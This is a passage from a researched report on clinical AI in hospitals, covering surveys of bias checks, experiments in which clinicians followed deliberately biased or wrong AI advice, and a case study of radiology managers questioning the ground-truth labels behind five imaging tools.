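Few reports from 2025 and 2026 describe hospital staff finding racial bias in a tool they already use. The published work is mostly surveys, methods and advice. For example, Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* presents a way to find bias in a dataset before anyone uses it to build a tool.

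One reason may be that many hospitals don't check their models for bias. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests* describes an analysis of 2,425 US hospitals surveyed in 2023. About 65% used predictive models, and of these, 61% said they had checked the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The figures don't measure how good the checks were, and a hospital that only compared PPVs could have reported checking for bias.

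Hospitals with more money, or with staff who built their own models, were more likely to check their predictive tools. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that 79% of hospitals got such tools from the company that supplied their record software. The researchers suggest that some hospitals skip the checks because they cost too much, the hospitals lack the skills or they think nobody requires it. Hospitals may also find and correct problems without publishing anything.

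Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a speaker at a conference in March compared a biased tool to a contaminated batch of anaesthetic, which a hospital would pull immediately. Pulling a tool is right if patients are better off without it, but that is less clear for the care-management score. Without the score, the hospital would still have had to choose patients for the programme, and its doctors' choices had shown little sign of correcting the bias, whereas changing the label the score was trained to predict removed most of it.

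## Whether clinicians notice a wrong or biased tool: the experiments

The doctors who chose patients for care management left most of the score's racial bias in place, but we can't tell from hospital records whether any of them noticed it. Experiments come closer to answering this: researchers give clinicians cases with a known diagnosis, make the tool wrong on purpose, and count how many answers the clinicians get right. This measures what clinicians decide, which can differ from what they notice, because a doctor may find a prediction odd and follow it anyway.

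### A model that was wrong about older patients

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one such experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the body with enough oxygen. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient may have more than one, and each needs a different treatment.

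According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Each worked through nine written cases with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each of the three conditions was present. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

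Some of the predictions came from a sound model and others from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Such a fault can also arise by accident. If doctors have often missed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn that women are at low risk of it.

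About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap that coloured the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The table adds the reported changes to 73%, the share of judgements that clinicians got right without AI.

| Correct diagnoses | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 76% | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% | 64% |

Without heatmaps, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while the sound model raised it by only 2.9. On these figures, a tool that behaved like a biased model in more than about one case in five would leave clinicians less accurate on average than no tool. The average also doesn't show which patients are harmed. If the errors all fall on patients over 80, the tool could be dangerous for them even if it helps everyone else.

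The loss was mainly in specificity, so clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. An 82-year-old with heart failure might get antibiotics because the model wrongly indicated pneumonia.

### Why the heatmaps did not help

For the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which is common in old people and has nothing to do with pneumonia. The researchers thought this was obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. But the heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points, too little to count as a clear effect.

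Jabbour says, in Malcom and Smith, that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. This takes four steps. The clinician has to look at the heatmap, know that the colours show what influenced the model rather than where the disease is, see that the coloured area is irrelevant, and conclude that the prediction should be disregarded. If 70% of the clinicians who reached each step completed it, only 24% would complete all four. Those who did would still have to make a difficult diagnosis on their own.

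The participants were clinicians who treat such patients, and specialists in reading images might have understood the heatmaps better. The clinicians also saw only six cases with AI, too few to realise that the model rated pneumonia as likely in every very old patient. The experiment therefore tested whether an explanation helps clinicians notice a bias in a single case, not whether they would notice it with experience.

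Explanations may still improve the use of a sound tool. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 53 included explanations or displays of the tool's uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these made the tool easier to interpret and clinicians more accurate. In 22, the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the tool too much. Some studies found both.

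### Explanations that contradict each other

An explanation can also be wrong even when the prediction is right. Software that explains a complex model usually works out afterwards which inputs mattered, and different methods can give different answers for the same prediction.

Between February and July 2024, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units conflicting explanations for the same alerts. The tool predicted up to eight hours ahead that a patient would get worse, and two methods each listed the three main reasons for its alert. For one patient, one method ranked first the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while the other did not list it. For the second patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

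The contradictions did not bother the clinicians much, as long as the alert was correct. Most treated an alert as a reason to examine the patient, whatever explanation came with it. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff had to find out what was wrong.

This is a sensible way to respond to a correct alert, and every alert in the interviews was correct. It would work badly with Jabbour's biased models, because their strange explanations were the sign that something was wrong. One doctor preferred the explanation that fitted what he or she already believed about the patient, but a faulty model can easily give an explanation that seems plausible. None of the 14 people interviewed had used an AI-driven tool at work, so the interviews show only what they expected to do.

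### Radiologists given the wrong category

Radiologists rate mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, in which categories 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

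| Mammograms rated correctly | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow it than the other two groups. In practice, such errors would send healthy women for needless tests.

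These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so they don't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy compared with no advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of these mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45. If they would have rated only 50% correctly, the rise and the fall were each about 30 points.

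Even when the suggestion was correct, the radiologists gave a different, wrong rating in nearly one case in five. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the last 40 mammograms right, or 70%. If the table's percentages apply to those 40, the very experienced radiologists got 71% right overall and the inexperienced ones 62%, so the inexperienced group would have done better by copying.

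A smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, once with AI marks and once without. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, so a larger test might find that false marks affect very experienced readers too.

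Wrong reassurance can be as harmful as a wrong alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists were less likely to look at the cancers, and looked for less time when they did. The advice apparently changed where they searched, before they had found anything to judge. This supports the worry that the German stroke tool raised about clear results, although the AI here explicitly made a wrong suggestion rather than just leaving out a mark.

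### An instruction or a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the wording of biased advice matters. Between May and December 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training each read eight online summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

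Researchers made the AI biased by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short example sentences. It then suggested calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received its output as an instruction, worded to say that the model "thinks you should call for police help". Others received only a flag showing that the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

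The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians. In the first two columns, a ratio of 1 means that race or religion made no difference to how often they called the police. For example, if they called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 51% of African-American men. The last column shows how strongly a suggestion to call the police influenced them.

| Advice | African-American or Caucasian | Muslim or religion not mentioned | Effect of a suggestion to call the police |
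|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians showed no clear bias without AI. They called the police more often for African-American men and for Muslim men when the AI gave biased instructions, but not when it gave biased flags. Clinical training offered little protection, as non-clinicians responded to biased instructions in much the same way.

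The ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with instructions and 1.12 with flags, but with only about 80 or 90 clinicians in each group, that gap could be due to chance. The gap for Muslim men is less likely to be due to chance, and clinicians were clearly more likely to follow the biased model's instructions than its flags. Adam and colleagues also acknowledge that stating a man's race or religion outright may have made participants more cautious, so the test could have missed biases of their own.

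The clinicians who ignored the biased flags may not have noticed the bias. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have found this unreasonable. In that case they noticed too many alarms, as the nurses at Michigan and the radiologists at the VA did, and avoided the model's bias by accident. A biased tool that raised a normal number of alarms might have influenced them more.

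Flags also weaken good advice. When the model was unbiased, the effect of its suggestions was 2.74 with instructions and 1.57 with flags. A flag is therefore the better choice when clinicians can judge the case themselves and the tool may be biased. Of the remedies, wording has the most direct evidence against a biased tool, but that evidence comes from one online experiment about a decision that is only partly medical. An informatics manager may be able to change an alert's wording without changing the model, but no managers took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show which wording they would choose.

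### Hiding the wrong predictions

Another possible remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as she would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states, again with cases of respiratory failure.

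Each clinician reviewed three cases without AI, then six with it. Three of those six included at least one prediction that was mostly wrong. 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones, and first had to confirm that this message didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only the decisions where the tool's prediction was wrong or withheld, and the same decisions made without AI.

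| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated for a condition they did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients not treated for a condition they had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed needed treatment as often as when they saw wrong predictions, and more often than when they worked without AI. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

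Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the displayed predictions may have drawn their attention away from the condition without one. Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the tool rates pneumonia as likely but withholds its prediction for heart failure. The doctor has found an explanation for the breathlessness, orders antibiotics, and may not consider heart failure.

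A third possible reason is that clinicians may have been tired by the time they reached the cases with AI, which always came after those without it. Tiredness could explain why missed treatments rose equally in both groups. But the 2023 experiment also started without AI, and accuracy still rose with the sound model, so tiredness probably explains only part of the increase.

The results also show a best case for withholding, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They included a few correct predictions among the hidden ones for realism. A real tool would have to rely on uncertainty estimates, so it would still display wrong predictions that had high confidence scores.

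Missed treatment was 2 percentage points more common with withheld predictions than without AI among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, and 13 points more common among the rest. Experience may help, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. The randomised evidence for withholding predictions is therefore mixed, and a hospital that adopts this approach should count missed cases as well as false alarms.

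### Advice from language models

Doctors now also get diagnostic advice from large language models, which explain their suggestions in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, raises the concern that such language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, comparing physicians who got recommendations containing errors from a large language model with physicians who got error-free ones. All had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, and the assessors who graded the answers did not know which advice each physician had received.

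Voluntary use makes this trial more realistic than one that puts a prediction on every screen, because a wary physician can choose not to use the model. But like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers compared wrong advice with correct advice. That comparison can isolate the effect of the errors, but not whether physicians do worse with a faulty model than with no model.

The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), in which 72 AI-trained physicians each assessed six cases. The nudge combines information about the model's general accuracy with a colour showing how much confidence each recommendation deserves, according to the trial's entry on DecenTrialz. Because the colour varies from case to case, it addresses trust calibration directly, but it can help only if it usually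 shows lower confidence when the model is wrong. Showing high confidence in a wrong recommendation would make matters worse.

### How often studies find misplaced trust

These experiments made tools fail on purpose. Strong and colleagues' review is broader, but only 57 of its 140 studies measured trust. Of those 57, 28 found that clinicians came to trust the tool more, felt more confident or became more willing to use it, and 11 found that clinicians' trust matched how good the tool was.

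Ten of the 57 studies found trust that was misplaced or had harmful effects. In some, clinicians accepted wrong recommendations. In others, they dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the tool, and in others still, trust collapsed after an error even though the tool was performing as well as expected. The review does not count these three kinds of finding separately, so it can't show whether too much trust is more common than too little.

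Ten in 57 is also a poor estimate of how often clinicians misplace their trust, because most of the studies relied on self-reported trust and only six measured how well trust matched the tool's accuracy.

If one visible mistake can put clinicians off a tool that is working as promised, managers have another reason to tell them before launch how many errors to expect.

### Short cases and real work

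One objection to these experiments is that none took place on a ward. Clinicians in the 2025 withholding study spent about 20 minutes on nine cases and received a $50 gift card. They had no patient to re-examine and no colleague to ask, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. The mix of cases can also differ from normal practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from a group of women half of whom had cancer, a far higher proportion than in any screening programme.

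The lack of repeated exposure probably matters most. In the field, clinicians often seem too sceptical rather than too trusting. The VA's radiologists and Urbanside's children's radiologists, for example, had seen their tools fail many times. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the first weeks with a new tool, or to a newly arrived junior doctor, than to a department that has used its tool for years.

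But clinicians who use a tool for years learn only from the errors they discover. In the 2025 study, at least four physicians independently reviewed each patient's records to establish the true diagnoses. A doctor on the ward gets no such review. If she gives antibiotics, steroids and diuretics together and the patient recovers, she may never learn which of the three conditions the patient had, or whether the tool was right. She is also unlikely to notice that a model overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in patients over 80, because pneumonia is common among them.

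Real stakes could change the results in either direction. A doctor who is responsible for a patient may check more carefully, or may have less time and worry about having to justify an override. Colleagues can catch an error, but they can also be swayed by the same output, as the second readers in the Danish screening service might have been.

More lifelike experiments would settle some of this. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians questioned a simulated patient by voice while an AI made suggestions, and the researchers recorded how often a wrong suggestion became the physician's diagnosis. A hospital could go further by running a new tool but hiding its output for some patients, then comparing decisions made with and without that output. It should not deliberately give staff wrong information about real patients, so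 experiments with invented or past cases will remain the main way to test how people respond to a tool that researchers know is wrong.

### Judging first, training and feedback

Clinicians might resist wrong advice better if they committed to an answer before seeing the tool's. In the 2025 withholding study, clinicians read the case first but did not have to record a diagnosis before the predictions appeared, and the wrong predictions still influenced them.

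In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors read 20 chest X-rays. For each one, they recorded whether they saw a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) before seeing the AI's annotation and deciding whether to order a CT scan. This design captures every change of mind. But all the doctors answered first, so the study can't show whether answering first protected them. The best evidence for judging before seeing the AI's output is still observational and comes from Urbanside's radiologists, who differed from the experiments' participants in many other ways.

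Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice may also benefit less from that advice when it is correct. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, note that a second opinion may not influence experts who have already made up their minds. They watched 25 physicians think aloud about complex sepsis cases while using other kinds of AI information, such as unusual features of the patient or what other doctors had done. Such information can help while a doctor is still reasoning, whereas a recommendation that comes afterwards mostly gives her something to agree or disagree with.

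More studies address training, but few isolate its effect. Strong and colleagues report that 35 of the 140 studies they reviewed identified training as important. Clinicians who learned about a particular tool and its uncertainty tended to perform better and rely on it more appropriately, especially if they were novices. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial, tested access to a language model among 60 physicians who had all had general training in AI, so it can't show what that training achieved. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the training and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

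Dratsch made similar suggestions to RSNA, the radiology society that published his study. He proposed showing the probability of each result, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are reasonable, but his experiment did not test them.

The argument for feedback is the strongest, but there is little direct evidence for it. Strong and colleagues link feedback on a tool's performance to better-calibrated trust, but none of these experiments tested feedback on its own. A trial could send one group of clinicians a monthly list of cases where they disagreed with the tool, with the final diagnoses, and later test them and a control group on cases with planted errors. Such lists should help with frequent mistakes, such as false marks on calcium, but a difference in the tool's performance between patient groups would show up only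 in hospital-wide figures.

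## Managers testing five radiology tools before buying

The researchers who ran these experiments knew the correct diagnosis for every case, but managers who test a tool before their hospital adopts it often do not. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf watched managers discover this at Urbanside, where chest radiologists examined their tool's marks and breast radiologists ignored theirs. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), they followed the evaluation of five tools from January to November 2019, observing 31 evaluation meetings and holding 22 interviews.

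### Managers who still read scans

The study covers 23 "managers", its term for qualified radiologists who helped decide which AI tools their part of the department would adopt. Some were department chairs, while others led AI research projects, tested vendors' products or worked as AI specialists with medical training. Most still read scans daily or weekly.

The chairs were clearly middle managers, since they ran departments within a larger hospital. A junior radiologist in charge of a pilot may have had no staff to direct, but she still had to turn general enthusiasm for AI into a decision about one tool. One manager described a constant struggle between the hospital's "bottom line" and doing their best for patients.

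These managers were radiologists, so they could look at a tool's output and see that it was wrong. A manager without that training would have had to rely on the accuracy figures or ask someone else.

### High scores and poor pilots

The managers found the tools through journal articles, regulatory filings, media stories and vendors' presentations, and hoped the tools would make diagnoses quicker or more accurate. Only the breast ultrasound tool came from a vendor. Two others were open source, and research groups, one of them affiliated with Urbanside, had built the remaining two. The managers were therefore deciding whether to adopt most of the tools rather than whether to buy them.

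| Tool | Developers' accuracy figure | Developers' correct answers | Correct answers in Urbanside's pilot | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour (outlines three regions on MRI) | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts' outlines, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist's outlines | Continue |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two pediatric radiologists | Continue |
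| Chest X-ray triage (moves urgent scans up the queue) | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Continue |
| Mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis | Unclear |

The accuracy figures are AUCs, except for the brain tumour tool, whose figures measure how well its outlines match an expert's. Radiologists have used AUCs to judge imaging equipment for decades, and the managers treated them as a quick guide to whether a tool was better than their own staff. The developers' reports encouraged this by listing AUCs higher than the radiologists', by 0.11 for the mammogram tool and about 0.05 for the ultrasound tool.

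But an AUC is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. Developers call these labels the ground truth and count a tool's output as correct if it matches them. The managers asked early on who had produced the labels, and they trusted experienced specialists more than novices. They did not yet ask how the specialists had decided on the labels.

Next, the managers ran each tool on Urbanside's images and compared the output with labels from their own experts. None of the five met expectations. The brain tumour tool highlighted irrelevant tissue and left out important parts of the tumour, and one manager complained that it "takes half the scalp with it". Lebovitz and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the pilots, so outsiders can't tell how far each tool fell short. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), an article for managers by the same three researchers,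 says only that several of the tools did extremely poorly.

### Correct answers that experts doubted

The bone-age tool's developers treated the average of three pediatric radiologists' estimates as the correct answer, but no later test can reveal a child's true bone age. Radiologists use different atlases and methods, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. The managers wondered whether the tool had been trained to a different standard than their own radiologists. They then realised that they didn't know how consistent those radiologists were, even though the pilot had treated the average of two of their estimates as correct.

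For the brain tumour tool, one of four experts had outlined each tumour by hand, and a neuroradiologist had revised and approved the outline. Changes at a tumour's edge help doctors plan treatment, but the edge is hard to see on a scan, and neuroradiologists have several standards for drawing it, which give different outlines. When the pilot went badly, the managers projected one of Urbanside's own expert outlines and found patchy areas in the tumour's core. The outline met the department's protocol, and one manager began to doubt the protocol.

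A biopsy can show whether a suspicious area in the breast is cancer, so the breast tools raised a different problem. According to the 2021 paper, the mammogram tool's developers used biopsy results as labels. In the 2023 article, Lebovitz and colleagues write instead that a panel of radiologists labelled each case from a single mammogram. Perhaps the panel supplied the human scores that the tool beat. If so, the labels would have been sound but the test unfair to the radiologists, who normally compare a mammogram with older ones. Not doing so counts as malpractice in their field.

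In its own pilots of the two breast tools, Urbanside used weaker labels than the 2021 paper reports for the tools' developers. If a tool correctly marked a cancer that the one radiologist had missed, the pilot would have counted the mark as a false positive. The managers knew this and were reluctant to draw firm conclusions.

### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Know-what is the answer an expert gives, such as "malignant" or a bone age of nine years, which a developer can store as a label. Know-how is the practice an expert uses to reach a sound answer. A breast radiologist compares older images, looks at an ultrasound, considers the patient's age and family history, and asks for another scan or a colleague's opinion if she is unsure. The tools learned to reproduce the final answer from a few images, without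 most of these steps.

The distinction helps explain why a tool that sees two cropped ultrasound images might do worse than a doctor who knows the patient. But know-how is valuable because it leads to right answers more often, and the managers had no measure of how often it did at Urbanside. A tool could also reach better answers than the experts without imitating their methods.

The pilots may also have gone badly because of dataset shift, which is a simpler explanation. The brain tumour tool's developers had used clean research images, and Urbanside's everyday scans were messier. Doubtful labels can't explain the error with the scalp, because no standard for outlining a brain tumour includes the scalp. The managers could have checked by asking Urbanside's experts to label some of the developers' images. If the tool had matched those labels, the problem was probably Urbanside's scans, and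 if it had not, the two groups of experts were probably applying different standards.

### Matching 95% of the labels

An invented example shows how much harm doubtful labels can do. Developers test a tool on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease. The radiologist who labels the scans misses 30 of the 100 and wrongly labels 30 healthy scans as diseased, so she labels 100 scans as diseased and 900 as healthy. The tool flags 80 of the first group and 30 of the second, so it agrees with 950 of her 1,000 labels.

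Suppose the tool was trained on labels like hers and makes most of the same mistakes. Of its 80 flags on scans she labelled as diseased, 56 are correct, but only one of its other 30 flags is. The table compares this tool with one that never makes a mistake.

| | Tool that learned from the labels | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 95% | 94% |
| Patients with the disease whom it flags | 57 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
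| Healthy patients whom it flags | 53 of 900 | 0 of 900 |

The perfect tool scores lower because the test marks it wrong on all 60 scans that the radiologist mislabeled. Those are only 6% of the scans, whereas Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that found diagnostic errors in 10% to 20% of cases.

A hospital's own pilot might not reveal the fault either, because its radiologists may miss the same kinds of case as the person who labelled the developers' scans. Urbanside's managers closely examined how experts produced the labels only after disappointing pilot results, which in Weick's terms were an interruption. If a tool had made the same mistakes as their own experts, the managers might have had no reason to question the labels.

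### Why three tools went ahead

The managers decided to go further with three of the five tools. One manager thought the department's existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that "almost anything would be an improvement". This is a weak argument for a tool that counts scalp as tumour, because doctors may trust a precise volume more than an estimate they know is rough. The managers also hoped that the brain tumour and bone-age tools would save time, though the pilots had not measured this.

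The case for the chest triage tool was stronger. It only changed the order of the queue, and a radiologist would still read every scan, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms. They had also changed one label before the pilot to suit how they planned to use the tool, so that an enlarged heart counted as normal and would not move a scan up the queue.

The department chair had already approved the triage tool, and one manager said nobody would question it as long as it was efficient. This was effective sensegiving, and it could have discouraged managers from asking how often the tool left urgent scans at the back of the queue.

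The two breast tools could not be justified as easily. The ultrasound tool could also slow radiologists down, because they had to draw a box around each suspicious area in two views. According to the 2023 article, the managers who examined a breast cancer tool decided to work with the hospital's data scientists on a new one with better labels.

### What to ask about the labels

Lebovitz and colleagues advise managers to ask the vendor about the labels and to check the answers against technical reports and, for regulated products in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's website. They consider a vendor's reluctance to answer to be a serious warning. In an article for Warwick Business School, Lifshitz-Assaf adds that a hospital should start a pilot only once it is satisfied with the answers.

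A manager first needs to know who labelled the data. If students did, a high score shows mainly that the tool can reproduce students' labels, and she should ask for a test against specialists. If the labels came from specialists who use a different atlas or protocol, she should expect the tool's results to differ regularly from her own staff's and find out whether the vendor can adjust it.

The evidence the labellers had also matters. If they saw only the image given to the tool, its score shows how well it matches a quick look. The tool might still be useful for sorting a queue, but the score would be a poor reason to rely on it to decide who needs a biopsy.

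The manager should then ask how often the radiologists who labelled the scans disagreed. If two radiologists give the same answer for only 85% of scans, a tool that agrees with one of them 95% of the time has probably learned that person's habits as well as the signs of disease. She would do better to test the tool against several readers, and to treat a disagreement between the tool and a reader much like one between colleagues.

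Finally, she should ask whether anyone checked the labels against what later happened to the patients. A yes is the best answer, but she should then ask which patients were included. Most patients never have a biopsy, so a test limited to those who did provides little evidence about cancers that nobody suspected. If nobody checked outcomes, she could run the tool on her hospital's scans from a few years ago, because the records already contain the later diagnoses.

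Outcomes matter for detecting bias too. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI, warns that a tool tested against doctors' past diagnoses may appear accurate because it repeats their underdiagnosis of one group. Such a test can also make a tool look worse than it is, if the tool correctly finds illness that doctors overlooked.

Vendors may not have good answers. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of AI for finding infections around the roots of teeth, covers 44 studies. In 34 of them, the label came from someone reading the same X-ray the AI read, or its source could not be established. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy* found no study that had checked its labels against patients' outcomes. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*,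 which covers tools that read eye images, found that for about a third of 167 test datasets, developers did not report how many people had labelled the images.

### Can ordinary hospitals do this?

Urbanside had specialists in every field where it tested a tool, data scientists to debate with, and managers who could spare one to two hours for each of many meetings. Few hospitals have all of these, and developers have since replaced many tools from that period. The questions remain relevant, though, because most labels still come from people looking at images.

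Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals with predictive AI reported checking all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 63% a year earlier. The share that checked for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to do either. Department leaders were among those responsible for evaluation in 60% of hospitals, so this is often a middle manager's job.

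These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their tools, since some of the checks may have relied on doubtful labels. The survey also covers only tools linked to the patient record, which leaves out some radiology software. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images in 2025. Of those, 73% got it only from sources other than their record vendor, so their managers have to ask someone else about the labels.

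The best recent evidence on purchasing comes from England, where the National Health Service (NHS) gave 12 regional networks £21 million in 2023 to introduce AI for chest scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the networks through 51 interviews, 57 observations and 166 documents. Each network formed a panel of radiologists, IT staff and other specialists to compare four to nine bids.

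Some panel members felt unable to tell the bids apart. They had to read large amounts of documentation, some of it too technical for them, and could easily have missed important details. Some networks therefore asked each member to judge only the criteria they knew about. This made the work manageable, but answering a question about labels requires someone who understands both radiology and how developers test software. Panel members also complained that suppliers had hardly adapted their bids to local IT systems, and thought a demonstration on those systems would have helped.

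The hospitals tested on local images later than Urbanside did, while preparing to use a tool their network had already chosen. Their project teams tried the tools on past scans and then ran them in "shadow mode", in which a tool processes new scans but does not influence care. A test at that stage can still catch a serious fault, but the hospital has less freedom to reject the tool. The networks also had little time. They had expected to agree contracts by November 2023, but the three that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely signed theirs between March and September 2024.

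As with subgroup audits, a hospital may learn very little from a small test. If 5% of scans show the disease, 100 scans will include about five cases. A tool that finds four of those five could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 38% to 96%. With 1,000 scans and 40 of 50 cases found, the range is still 67% to 89%. The test that the Swedish radiologist recalled, on between a hundred and a thousand cases, could therefore have been anything from a rough check to a useful one.

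In *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics nevertheless advises hospitals to test tools themselves, even when a tool has the CE mark it needs for sale in Europe. In RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* (2026), the radiologist Eliot Siegel counts this testing among the hidden costs that buyers tend to ignore.

Smaller hospitals can share the work of testing AI tools. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (2025) suggests that clinics without enough staff collaborate with others that have similar equipment and patients. A vendor can also run its tool on a clinic's past scans and return the results, though the clinic should not share the correct answers until it has those results. The American College of Radiology offers software called AI-LAB for testing tools on a hospital's own data,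 according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026).

Some tools do perform equally well in different places. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes one whose accuracy did not differ noticeably between the hospitals. A manager at a similar hospital could reasonably run a smaller test of that tool if she trusts the labels.

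Even a thorough test may not stay useful for long. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026) covers eight NHS radiotherapy departments, six of which used AI to outline the organs that radiation should avoid. One department had used three tools in three consecutive years, and several had to switch when a supplier left the market. Each new tool has its own labels, so the department has to ask the same questions again.

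## Governing the tools without settled rules: radiology departments and ward managers

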